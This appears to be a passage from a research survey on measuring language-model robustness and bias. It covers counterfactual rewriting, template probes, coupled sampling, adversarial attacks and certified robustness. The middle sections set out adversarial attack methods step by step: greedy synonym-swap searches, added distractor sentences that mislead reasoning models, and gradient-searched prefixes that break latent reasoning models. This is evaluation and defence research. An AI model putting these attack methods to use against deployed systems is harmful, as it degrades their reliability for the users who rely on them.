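A program that only swaps names from a list returns "David said her husband loved the food, but teh service was slow", where "her" now seems to refer to another woman. The list can include pronouns, but "her" becomes "his" in this sentence and "him" in "we thanked her", so the program has to analyse the grammar. The word "husband" is harder to handle, because keeping it makes the marriage a same-sex one, and replacing it with "wife" changes a second person's sex as well as the customer's.

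Templates avoid the grammatical problems. The tester writes "A … customer said the service was slow" and fills the gap with "female" or "male", so each pair differs in only one word. But the template leaves out the marriage, the food and the typing error. Few reviewers would write "a male customer", so the odd phrase itself may affect the model's prediction.

A human editor might write "David said his wife loved the food, but the service was slow". This reads naturally, but the editor has also corrected "teh", perhaps without noticing. Another editor might have kept the word "husband". Researchers have still built test sets by hand, despite these differences and the time it takes.

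A language model told to make the customer a man and change nothing else might return "David mentioned that his wife really enjoyed the food, although the service was a little slow". The model gets the pronouns right and costs very little to use. But it has also corrected the typing error and softened the complaint, which would spoil a test of sentiment.

### What a correct edit changes

Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, in *CoBe*, give a causal standard for judging such edits, based on Judea Pearl's account of counterfactuals. The editor first infers from the text which background facts probably produced the events. The editor then changes the chosen event by an imagined intervention from outside, and finally works out what would have followed. Whatever the changed event causes, directly or through other events, must change with it. Everything else must stay. In symbols, if the event A was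 in fact a′ and the editor sets it to a, the new text should be a draw from

P( T(A = a) | A = a′ )

where T(A = a) is the counterfactual text.

In one example, a surgeon sees a fractured femur on a scan and schedules an operation, which the staff prepare as usual. Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to rewrite the text as if he had recommended physiotherapy instead. In a correct edit, the bone is still broken and the recommendation baffles the staff. The model wrote that the bone was intact, with some inflammation of the soft tissue, for which surgeons usually do recommend physiotherapy. If a tester used the original and this edit to find out how a model responds to a change in treatment alone, the changed diagnosis could account for any difference in its responses.

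A rewriter can also copy a spurious correlation into the test pair. In another example, a professor has noticed that the night sky stays clear whenever he plays classical music on the drive to his observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked what would have happened if he had played the music, and it produced a version in which the sky was clear.

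By this standard, correcting "teh" in the review was a mistake, because the customer's sex did not cause the typing error. Whether to change "husband" is less clear, because Maria's sex probably influenced whom she married. The correct word is "wife" if the tester holds fixed that the customer is heterosexual, but "husband" if the tester holds fixed that the customer is attracted to men. The sentence is compatible with both, so the tester has to decide which fact to hold fixed and should report the decision.

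Raghavan and colleagues tested eight models on 2,377 scenarios, which average 38 words. A response failed if it changed something that was not downstream, left something downstream unchanged, used the wrong connective (such as "due to" where "despite" was now needed), moved a quantity in the wrong direction, or altered an unstated background condition. GPT-5.4-Pro passed on 55.7% of requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 52.4%. The five smaller open models scored between 33.6% and 48.5%. The models generally changed events that were not downstream more often than they left downstream events unchanged.

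These scores are probably too low. The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was itself one of the tested models, and it was stricter than human experts. On 100 responses that three experts also rated, it disagreed with their majority 23 times, 21 of them by rejecting an edit that the experts had accepted. The published precision and recall imply that the experts accepted 67 of the 100 and the judge 48. Raghavan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the experts' gaps in specialist knowledge and grammar. Some of the marking criteria are also debatable. In one story, a visitor to a temple hears that parking fills up early and leaves home before sunrise. GPT-5.4-Pro was asked to make parking plentiful and had the visitor leave after sunrise. This counted as an error, although a person who expects to find a space might well leave later.

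The scenarios also contain more causal structure than most robustness tests, where an edit may change only a name on a form. The pass rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a simple swap goes wrong. They are better evidence about edits to attributes such as race or sex, which can affect many other facts in a text.

### Templates and the unmarked group

Templates leave no room for a rewriter to change the diagnosis, but they may not give the cleanest comparisons, given a pattern reported by Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*. They filled templates with adjectives for six racial or ethnic groups and had models label the sentences as positive, neutral or negative. One set of templates included "It was a splendid show of … heritage", another described occupations ("A … cartoonist is a person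 who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics"), and a third made short statements about a person.

For each group, they computed the share of positive or neutral sentences that a model wrongly classified as negative, then subtracted the average share across all groups. If a model makes this error on 30% of one group's sentences and the average is 20%, the group's gap is +10 percentage points. They computed a second gap for sentences wrongly classified as positive.

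On the first set of templates, most of the models trained for the task called White-associated sentences negative significantly more often than average. All of these models wrongly called such sentences positive significantly less often than average. Taken at face value, these results would suggest that the models were biased against White people, often in much the same way as against African Americans.

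Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that this is a real bias. They suspect that it comes from markedness, the habit of naming a characteristic only when it departs from an assumed default. American writers may say "a Black president" but usually call a white one just "a president". A sentence about "a White cartoonist" would then be more unusual in the text from which models learn than the same sentence about an Asian cartoonist, so changing that one word also changes how natural the sentence is.

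The first version of *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024) reports the distance between the highest and lowest group gap, averaged over the three template sets. For errors towards "negative", this distance ranged from 20.7 percentage points for Llama-2-13B to 2.0 for the newer Llama-3-8B. For errors towards "positive", it ranged from 15.4 points for a RoBERTa model to 8.9 for Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B may have improved on Llama-2-13B partly because it made fewer errors overall. It labeled 82.2% of the sentences in the first template set correctly, compared with 64.7% for Llama-2-13B.

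The pattern also appeared when the researchers prompted models without training them for the task, so the extra training is unlikely to be the cause. Accuracy was lower in this experiment, between 43.3% and 71.6% (random guessing would give about 33%). Neither experiment tests the markedness explanation directly. Another possibility is that people who write "White" explicitly are often writing about racial conflict, and models have learned the negative tone of those texts. Under either explanation, the template would measure associations of the word "White" that may not apply to texts about white people that never mention race.

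One remedy is to compare "a Black president" with "a president", but those phrases differ in length and in how much they reveal. Kohankhaki and colleagues point to studies that did not show the strange pattern and that took group membership from records or from how people identify themselves. Taking membership from these sources keeps the wording natural, but it has the same weakness as other group comparisons, since different people wrote the texts being compared.

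An earlier paper, *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, raised a related problem. It rewrote published templates without changing their meaning, to see whether the measured bias would stay the same, and concluded that measuring bias with templates is unreliable.

### Rewriting twice

Rewriting by a language model keeps the variety of real texts, but the rewriter adds habits of its own. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a way to make many of these habits cancel. They studied reward models, which learn from human preferences to score responses and which developers then use to train other models. They wanted to know how much a score depends on one attribute of the response, such as its length or sentiment. With W for the attribute, R for the score, x for the prompt and Y(w) for the response there would have been had W been w, the quantity they wanted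 was the average treatment effect:

ATE = E[ R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0)) ]

The simplest estimate with a rewriter compares each original with its rewrite. Their rewriter, GPT-4o, corrected spelling mistakes whether or not anyone had asked it to. To measure the damage, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typing errors only to the reviews that do. One review fared as follows:

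| Version | Starts with | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Vowel | Many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | Consonant | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Vowel | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, because both have correct spelling. RATE always compares two rewrites. It rewrites a text to have the opposite value of the attribute, rewrites the result back, and subtracts the score of the rewrite without the attribute from the score of the rewrite with it.

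Some algebra shows why this works. Suppose the original has the attribute and scores A₁ + q. Here A₁ is the contribution of the attribute and of everything that the rewriter never touches, such as the topic, and q is the contribution of things it may alter, such as spelling. The first rewrite scores A₀ + e, and the rewrite of the rewrite scores A₁ + e′, where e and e′ reflect the rewriter's habits. Then

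original − rewrite = (A₁ − A₀) + (q − e)

rewrite of rewrite − rewrite = (A₁ − A₀) + (e′ − e)

The difference q − e does not disappear with more data if the originals contain errors that the rewrites lack. The difference e′ − e averages to zero if the rewriter has the same habits in both directions. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under this assumption and a second one, that the score is a sum in which the contribution of the altered features does not depend on the attribute or the topic. The formulas already make the second assumption.

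In the full vowel experiment, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the proportion of misspelled words increased, while the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of group averages became more negative. Another test measured the effect of review length on a sentiment classifier, using samples of 9,374 reviews in which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. The comparison of averages followed this artificial correlation. Both rewriting methods gave effects near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted as the correlation grew.

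The methods also disagreed on real reward models, where the true effects are unknown. Comparing averages gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, and smaller effects of sentiment. Developers have long worried that reward models favour long answers, but Reber and colleagues suggest that much of this "length bias" may come from the way people measured it. The reward model NCSOFT was meant to correct the length bias of another, FsfairX. By RATE's estimate, it had improved less than it seemed, and it may have started to penalise complexity. The method is also cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

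The assumption that a rewriter has the same habits in both directions is weakest for personal attributes. If it makes a complaint politer when changing Maria to David, and blunter when changing David back to Maria, the changes in tone will not cancel. The estimated effect of sex on the model's prediction will then include the effect of the rewriter's stereotypes.

Errors of logic may not cancel either. In one example from *RATE*, a reviewer says he was being kind in giving a film 2 instead of 1, because it was the worst he had seen. GPT-4o made the review positive by changing "worst" to "best" but left the rating at 2. Changing "best" back to "worst" makes the text sensible again, so any penalty for incoherence would apply to only one of the two versions and would count as an effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging the quality of rewrites is subjective, and recommend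 reading them and revising the instructions. Yang and colleagues call every such edit a compound treatment, because it changes incidental wording along with the factor, and use harmless paraphrases as a control instead.

### Editing the representation

Some texts have no plausible counterfactual version. A sentence about a woman giving birth in a restaurant's car park cannot become one about a man without turning into a different story. Lemberger and Saillenfest avoid the problem by applying the projection and regression described earlier to the text's representation. For a factor with two values, the projection removes a single direction from a space with hundreds of dimensions. If x⊥ is what remains, they fill in the missing component as

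x∥(z) = W(z) x⊥ + b(z)

where they fit the coefficients W(z) and b(z) by regression on real texts that have the value z.

The regression gives the average component among texts of the other kind with the same x⊥. Anything unusual about the original that the regression does not explain is lost, so the result is a typical text of the other kind rather than the text that this author would have written. The causal model assumes that the unexplained part for one value of the factor is independent of the unexplained part for any other value. This is the same kind of assumption as setting the correlation ρ to zero in Silva's example, and for the same reason data cannot confirm it.

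Nobody can proofread a list of numbers the way a person can check an edited text for an unswapped pronoun. Lemberger and Saillenfest want classifiers to give the same output for the altered numbers as for a genuine edited text. Testers can check this only when they can make a genuine edit, and then they have less need of the method. The projection removes only information that a linear predictor could use, so a more complex classifier might still recover the original value. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which the companies behind many commercial systems do not give.

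### The same random draws for both versions

Even a perfect counterfactual pair can get two different answers if the model samples each token (a word or part of a word) at random. In the earlier example, where an edit lowered the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, sampling alone accounted for about half of the disagreements.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes using the same random draws for both versions. It relies on a procedure known as the Gumbel-max method. For every possible token, the sampler draws a random number from a certain bell-like distribution (the Gumbel distribution), adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and outputs the token with the highest total. Each token then wins exactly as often as its probability requires. Suppose the draws are 0.20 for "yes" and 2.50 for "no":

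| Version | Total for "yes" | Total for "no" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | −0.05 + 0.20 = 0.15 | −3.00 + 2.50 = −0.50 | Yes |
| After the edit | −0.16 + 0.20 = 0.04 | −1.90 + 2.50 = 0.60 | No |

Both rows use the same draws, so the edit alone changed the answer. With most other draws, both versions would give the same answer. Overall, the answers differ in 10% of cases, equal to the change in probability, and every change is from "yes" to "no". If the edit doesn't change the probabilities, coupled runs never disagree.

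Coupling also reduces the number of samples needed to compare two models. If "yes" is correct, and one model gives it 95% of the time and the other 85%, the variance of the difference between their scores on one question is 0.175 with independent draws and 0.09 with shared draws, so sharing draws gives the same precision with about half as many samples. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports such reductions on benchmark datasets, in theory and in experiments. It also finds that coupling can change models' rankings when evaluators compare their answers in pairs.

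Often the text already exists and nobody recorded the random draws that produced it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives an algorithm that infers, from the observed text, which draws could have produced it, and uses it to study changes to the model itself, such as disabling one of its components. Running the altered model with the inferred draws shows how a particular sentence would have come out, while running it with new draws shows what the model tends to write.

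Inferring the draws always raises the probability of the token first observed, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out. In the example, if the first answer was "yes", the chance of "yes" after the edit is 0.85 / 0.95, or 89.5%, instead of 85%. The effect is much stronger for unlikely words. If a model with two options picked one that had a 5% chance, and the edit lowers that chance to 4%, the coupled version will pick the same option again 80% of the time. This follows from holding luck fixed, but in a long text it can preserve accidental word choices.

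Coupling also becomes less useful as two texts diverge, because each draw is tied to a position in the output. If one version contains an extra word, later draws apply to different parts of the sentence. And the tester must control the sampler, which is usually impossible through a company's public interface. If the answer is a single word and the company releases the probabilities, the tester can compare them directly without sampling.

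## Adversarial search and proofs of robustness

To measure how a model responds to rewording on average, a tester can draw rewordings at random. For the worst case, the tester has to look for the edit that does the most damage. If A(x) is the set of allowed versions of an input x, and y is the correct answer, the task is to find

x* = argmax_{x′ ∈ A(x)} ℓ( f(x′), y )

where ℓ is again the loss. If the model gets x right and x* wrong, x* is an adversarial example.

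The set A(x) is usually far too large to check in full. If each word of a 20-word sentence can be kept or replaced with one of five synonyms, there are 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take about 116,000 years. Testers therefore use shortcuts that try only the most promising edits. Any error they find is real, but they may miss errors among the versions they don't try, and only a mathematical proof can rule those out.

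### Distracting sentences and swapped words

Some attacks add text without changing the original. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to passages that a system had to answer questions about. Suppose a passage reports that Leeds hosted a chess final in 1998, and the question is which city hosted it. The added sentence might be "York hosted the draughts final in 1997." A person would still answer "Leeds", but a system that picks a city near words from the question may answer "York".

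Other attacks replace words in the text itself. TextFooler, a program from 2019, uses a greedy search, which makes the most damaging single change it can find, keeps it and moves on. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "a slow but rewarding film" a 90% probability of being positive. With invented probabilities, the search might go as follows:

1. The program removes each important word in turn. Without "rewarding" the probability falls to 35%, without "film" it falls to 88%, and without "slow" it rises to 96%. The program therefore starts with "rewarding".
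2. It collects words that a table of word meanings places close to "rewarding", and drops any that an automatic measure of sentence similarity rejects. "Satisfying", "worthwhile" and "lucrative" remain.
3. It tries all three. The probability is 88% with "satisfying", 81% with "worthwhile" and 56% with "lucrative". None of them changes the label, so the program keeps "lucrative", which did the most damage.
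4. It moves on to "film". With "movie" the probability is 54%, and with "flick" it is 43%. The label is now negative, and the search stops at "a slow but lucrative flick".

A greedy search never revisits an earlier choice, so it can miss words that do damage only in combination. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of edited sentences and repeatedly combines and alters the most damaging ones. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, compared the two searches under the same rules for allowed edits. With TextFooler's rules, the genetic search fooled BERT on 95.0% of film-review sentences and the greedy search on 91.1%, but the genetic search needed about 3,226 queries per sentence, compared with 77 for the greedy search.

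Two later programs, BERT-Attack and BAE, take their replacements from a language model, which proposes words that fit the surrounding text. Such a word can still mean the opposite of the one it replaces. For example, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, attacked a review that compared a film to "a bad high school production of grease". BAE changed "bad" to "great", and the classifier changed its label to positive. The genetic attack changed "grease", the name of a musical, to "lubrication".

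### When the model is right to change its answer

A critic who calls a film "lucrative" is describing its profits, so a classifier has some reason to become less confident that the review is positive. After the change from "bad" to "great", the classifier was right. Such edits do not show that a classifier is brittle, because they may also change the correct answer.

Searching for errors makes the problem worse, because an edit that changes the meaning is more likely to change the prediction. Suppose that 5% of a program's candidate edits change the meaning, and that the model rightly changes its answer on 90% of those and wrongly changes it on 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 edits, the model would rightly change its answer on 450 and wrongly on 95. The model would therefore be right in 83% of the apparent errors, even though only 5% of the candidate edits changed the meaning.

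Morris and colleagues asked people whether the edits preserved the meaning of the text, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both well below 4 ("agree"). In one of TextFooler's edits, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of the genetic attack's. Judges could tell real film-review sentences from edited ones 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

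*Elephant in the Room* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about a range of attacks. Most fooled the classifier, but the text they produced was often unnatural, and the original label often no longer fit it.

The researchers then gave TextFooler stricter rules, with thresholds that they set with the help of human ratings. TextFooler had required a similarity of at least 0.5 between a word and its replacement. The new version required 0.9, along with a similarity of 0.98 between the whole sentences and no new grammatical errors. The average rating for preserved meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three review datasets. The share of inputs on which the attack fooled BERT fell sharply:

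| Dataset | TextFooler's rules | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (film-review sentences) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word-similarity rule accounted for most of the fall in the success rate. Removing it raised the rate back to between 52.9% and 87.1%, while removing the grammar check raised it by less than two percentage points.

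Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. This may overstate the models' robustness, because a strict threshold also excludes some harmless edits that would have caused BERT to make errors. Some of the attacks that pass the threshold still expose clear errors. Changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed the predicted sentiment from negative to positive. Having people judge every successful edit would be better than relying on a threshold, but it costs more.

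How strict the rules should be depends on who would make the edits. Someone who wants to get a plagiarised essay past a detector needs it to be grammatical. Someone sharing an illegal copy of a book with willing readers can leave obvious signs of tampering, as long as the text still makes sense.

### Irrelevant sentences in maths problems

Researchers now often test reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, by adding a sentence, as Jia and Liang did. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for text that would make such models fail at maths. Because reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, they ran the search on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3. For each problem, another model proposed additions up to 20 times, taking earlier failures into account. They then tried the results on the reasoning model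 DeepSeek R1.

Of the 1,618 problems that V3 had solved, the search found altered versions of 574 that V3 got wrong. R1 also got 114 of these wrong. Human checkers found that only 60% of the altered problems had kept their meaning, and that R1's answer was incorrect in about 80% of those. So only about half of the apparent successes on R1 were errors on a problem whose meaning had not changed.

Rewording problems without a search changes the meaning of far fewer of them. In *TEMPER* (2026), language models rewrote maths problems in an emotional tone, and between 0.12% and 1.04% of the rewrites changed the mathematics, depending on the rewriter and its instructions. The two studies made different kinds of edits, so the comparison is imperfect, but we would expect a large gap if searching favours edits that change the meaning.

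Rajeev and colleagues chose three sentences that they could add to any problem, and tested them on 225 new problems. The figures below, from the first version of the paper, give the error rate relative to the unaltered problems. Matching each figure to its sentence assumes that the paper numbers the sentences in the order it lists them.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model trained on R1's outputs |
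|---|---|---|
| Advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| The fact that cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

Rajeev and colleagues write in their abstract that the sentence about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. But according to the table, it made no difference to R1 and raised the smaller model's error rate by about a quarter.

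The last row is also less striking than it looks, because it counts a problem as a failure if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to fail. R1's error rate was 1.5% on the unaltered problems and 4.5% by this count. If R1 ran three times on each unaltered problem, and each run independently had a 1.5% chance of failing, at least one run would fail on 4.4% of problems. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 8.2%, and the reported figure is 8.0%. Real errors cluster on hard problems, so three runs on the unaltered problems would probably produce fewer failures than this calculation predicts, but they would still be a fairer comparison than a single run. The results for single sentences are better evidence of an effect, although 1.5% of 225 problems is only three or four problems.

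It is also debatable whether the question about 175 is irrelevant. A student who heard it from a teacher might take it as a hint. In one geometry problem, R1 answered 61 when given the problem alone. With the question added, it ran into contradictions, wrote that the problem suggested a number around 175, and answered 175.

### More reasoning, and reasoning without words

OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025) tested whether o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks better when they spend more computation on reasoning. Attacks generally succeeded less often as the computation increased, with some important exceptions.

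A long chain of reasoning does not by itself show that a model is robust. On the geometry problem, R1 used 2,346 tokens without the hint and 16,420 with it. Across the altered problems, Rajeev and colleagues found that R1's response was more than twice as long as its response to the original problem in 16.2% of cases, and o1's in 9.9%. In OpenAI's experiments the researchers chose the amount of computation, whereas here the added text caused the extra length, which may partly reflect confusion. The longer response also takes more computation, even when the answer is right.

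Latent reasoning models go in the other direction. They carry out the intermediate steps in a handful of lists of numbers, often around ten, and write only the answer in words. This is much cheaper than writing out every step. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, tested whether it makes models easier to mislead. They used the models' internal numbers to guide a search for short prefixes that would raise the probability of a chosen wrong answer above that of the right one. On a sample of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell as follows:

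| Model | Reasons in | No prefix | Five-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Words | 40.7% | 25.3% |
| CODI, based on Llama-3.2-1B | Latent steps | 56.0% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Words | 77.3% | 61.4% |
| CoLaR, based on that DeepSeek model | Latent steps | 27.3% | 0.2% |

Numbers in the prefixes caused much of CODI's loss of accuracy. Number tokens appeared in 70% of the five-token prefixes for CODI but under 1% of those for Llama. A number in front of a maths problem may not be harmless, since a reader could take it for part of the problem. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the search could not use numbers. CODI's accuracy still fell from 56% to 26%, compared with 7.8% when numbers were allowed.

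Some of the gap between the two kinds of model may come from the search. Gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the answer, pass more easily through a few lists of numbers than through hundreds of words that a model has chosen one by one. But latent models also lost more accuracy in a test that did not use gradients, in which the researchers put irrelevant sentences containing numbers before each problem. Although the researchers describe this test as a measure of average robustness, it measures the worst case over a fixed set of sentences, because their formula counts a problem as solved only if the model answers correctly after every one of them.

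The researchers swapped the reasoning steps between the original and altered problems to test whether the prefixes work by disrupting the reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B, which reasons in words, solved 32.3% of the altered problems with the reasoning it produced for them and 70.3% with its reasoning from the originals, almost the same as its normal accuracy. CoLaR, a latent model, also recovered almost completely, from 0% to 25.3%. RoT, another latent model, solved only 1% of the altered problems even with the reasoning from the originals, so the prefix must have affected its answers in some other way.

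All the models tested are small, and each dataset's sample had 100 to 300 problems. The results are a warning about current ways of compressing reasoning, but Chen and colleagues do not present them as a full account of latent models.

### Proofs that cover every version

A proof of robustness shows, for a given input, that no allowed version changes the prediction. If a tester has both an attack and a method of proof for the same set of edits, then

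share broken by the attack ≤ true worst-case share ≤ share without a proof

The proof can cover 3.7 quadrillion versions without running any of them. This is easy for a classifier that averages word scores, like the one in Speer's tutorial. One looks up the scores of the six options for each of the 20 words and averages the lowest score from each position. If that average is above zero, the classifier rates every version positive. This takes 120 look-ups, and the answer is exact.

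A neural network mixes the words together in several layers, so it has no separate score for each word. Interval bound propagation instead tracks a range for every number in the network. The first ranges cover the numbers that represent the six options for each word. If a layer computes

z = b + Σᵢ wᵢ hᵢ, with each hᵢ between lᵢ and uᵢ

then the lowest possible z comes from using lᵢ wherever the weight wᵢ is positive and uᵢ wherever it is negative. The highest comes from doing the opposite. Many networks then replace negative numbers with zero, and one does the same to both ends of the range. Repeating this for every layer gives a range for the final score, and if the whole range is positive, so is every version of the sentence. The cost is about that of running the network twice.

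However, the ranges can be much too wide, because the method doesn't track which numbers occur together. Suppose that changing "film" to "movie" changes two numbers inside the network from 3 and 3 to 1 and 1, and that the final score is h₁ − h₂ + 0.5. The score is 0.5 for both words. But the method only records that each number lies between 1 and 3, so it computes a range of −1.5 to 2.5 for the score. It therefore cannot prove that the label stays positive, even though the label is positive for both words. The excess width builds up over the layers, so failing to prove that a model is robust is not evidence that it is brittle.

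Developers can train a network to keep its ranges narrow. Other developers have trained models with bounds that account for how the numbers vary together. These bounds are tighter but take more computation. Zhang and colleagues used models of both kinds but had to leave out BERT because there was no effective method for training it in this way.

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier because it needs only the classifier's outputs. A program makes many copies of the sentence, replacing each word with a random choice from that word's list of six options, and returns the label the classifier gives to the most copies.

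Suppose an attacker swaps a word for another whose own list shares five of its six options. One can then match up the random copies of the two sentences so that five out of six have the same word in that place. After m such swaps, a matched pair of copies is identical with probability (5/6)ᵐ, and identical copies get the same label. The winning label's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most 1 − (5/6)ᵐ. With two labels, it stays the winner if its original share was large enough:

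| Words swapped | Largest possible fall | Share of the vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 points | Over 66.7% |
| 2 | 30.6 points | Over 80.6% |
| 3 | 42.1 points | Over 92.1% |
| 4 | 51.8 points | No share is enough |

In this example, no guarantee is possible if the attacker can change more than three of the 20 words. If any two synonyms have exactly the same list, the random copies do not depend on which synonym the attacker used, so the vote is the same for all 3.7 quadrillion versions. But this requires sorting the vocabulary into separate groups and ignoring every difference within a group, and "good", "decent" and "passable" would be hard to sort without losing information. Smoothing also needs many runs for each answer, and because it estimates the vote from a sample, its guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so a single run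 of the original model may still go wrong.

### Fragile sentences just outside the test set

Even a perfect proof applies to one sentence and one list of allowed replacements. Zhang and colleagues examined what happens to sentences that differ slightly from those in the test set. An ordinary attack starts from a test sentence and looks for a harmful edit. They chose a pair of synonyms, such as "film" and "movie", and looked for a nearby sentence in which swapping one for the other changes the label. In symbols, for a test sentence x₀ and a pair of synonyms p, they looked for

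x̃ within k words of x₀ such that f(x̃ ⊕ p) ≠ f(x̃)

where x̃ ⊕ p is the sentence after the swap. The nearby sentence can have a different meaning from x₀, because the only comparison is between its own two versions. A language model proposed the changes, so that the sentences would sound natural, and the search kept the 20 most promising ones at each step.

They tried this on 872 film-review sentences. The models below had all had special training to resist synonym swaps, and the numbers are the percentage of test sentences for which each search succeeded:

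| Model | Genetic attack | BAE | Search nearby, up to 6 words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 28.0% | 63.1% | 88.4% |
| Convolutional network | 23.0% | 64.4% | 96.0% |
| LSTM | 24.0% | 61.0% | 77.5% |
| Transformer | 56.0% | 71.6% | 96.2% |

Without the special training, the genetic attack succeeded on 57% to 73% of sentences for the same four types of model, so the training helped. It helped much less against BAE, which can use words outside the list of synonyms. The search of nearby sentences succeeded on almost every sentence for two of the models, and it usually had to change only one or two words first. In the review that mentioned the musical, it changed "grease" to "musicals". The classifier then rated the review 60% likely to be negative with the word "bad" and 67% likely to be positive with "unhealthy" instead.

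"Unhealthy" is a poor synonym for "bad" in that sentence, so the validity problem arises here too. People labeled the sentiment of 100 successful examples before and after the swap. Their label stayed the same for 85% of the original sentences but only 71% of the nearby ones. Multiplying 96% by 71% suggests, as a rough estimate, that about two thirds of the test sentences had a nearby sentence where the search found a real failure.

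A search over so many sentences also sets a very demanding standard. With 20 proposals for each word of a 20-word sentence, there are about 76,000 ways to change two words. Any useful classifier is close to undecided about some sentences, and if two synonyms have even slightly different effects on its score, a thorough search will probably find a sentence where that difference changes the label. The size of the change in probability matters more than whether the label changes. In the example, the probability of positive rose from 40% to 67%, which is too large a change for a near-tie to explain.

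The same method can measure an average instead of a worst case. Zhang and colleagues swapped gendered words such as "actor" and "actress" and averaged the change in predicted sentiment over all the nearby sentences they had made. For this pair, they chose two test sentences where the swap had almost no effect and made 141,780 nearby sentences from them. "Actress" lowered the predicted sentiment very slightly on the original two, but raised it on average across the nearby sentences. Two sentences are too few to measure a bias. Even so, the 141,780 are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they are all variations on the same two.

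### Guarantees from random samples

Interval bounds need access to a network's weights, and they become too loose to be useful long before a network reaches the size of a modern chatbot. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) give a weaker guarantee that needs only the model's responses. They define a probability distribution over sets of prompts that differ in the group of people they mention, draw sets from it at random, and count how often the responses show bias. From that count they bound the probability of bias for that distribution.

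The mathematics is that of a coin with an unknown chance p of landing on "failure". The chance of seeing no failure in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. If 50 draws produce no failure, one can rule out every p for which that would have happened less than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ ≥ 0.05, so p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

The failure rate is therefore at most about 5.8%, with 95% confidence. If one of the 50 draws fails, the limit rises to 9.1%. To get the limit below 1%, a tester needs 299 draws without a failure. These numbers don't depend on the size of the model, so the approach works for systems where a full proof isn't feasible.

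The bound depends on how failures are judged. If a program judges whether responses are biased and misses half of the biased ones, the bound on the true rate doubles to 11.6%. The bound also applies only to prompts drawn from the stated distribution. If the tester drew short, polite questions in English, it doesn't cover long or angry ones.

Passing a test on random draws also doesn't protect a model against someone who searches for failures. A model with a true failure rate of 5% would pass 50 draws without a failure about 8% of the time, and a person who then tried 100 random prompts would have a 99.4% chance of finding a failure. Rare failures are even easier to miss. If a million of the 3.7 quadrillion versions of a sentence changed the prediction, 50 random draws would almost certainly include none of them, but a greedy search might find one in fewer than a hundred queries.

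## Measurements of ordinary rewording and formatting

Most people reword questions without trying to make a model fail. To measure the effect of this ordinary rewording, researchers collect harmless variants of a prompt, run the model on all of them and compare the results. This method estimates the typical variation within the set, not the worst case. It also rarely shows why a result changed, because two prompts with the same meaning often differ in several ways.

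### Layout and the spread of accuracy

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), an often-cited early study of prompt layout, ran the same tasks in formats that differed only in details such as capitals, spacing and the numbering of options. For each task it measured the spread, which is the accuracy in the best format minus the accuracy in the worst. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) cites the study's figure of a swing of up to 76 percentage points for the model LLaMA-2-13B, which is an extreme result rather than a typical one.

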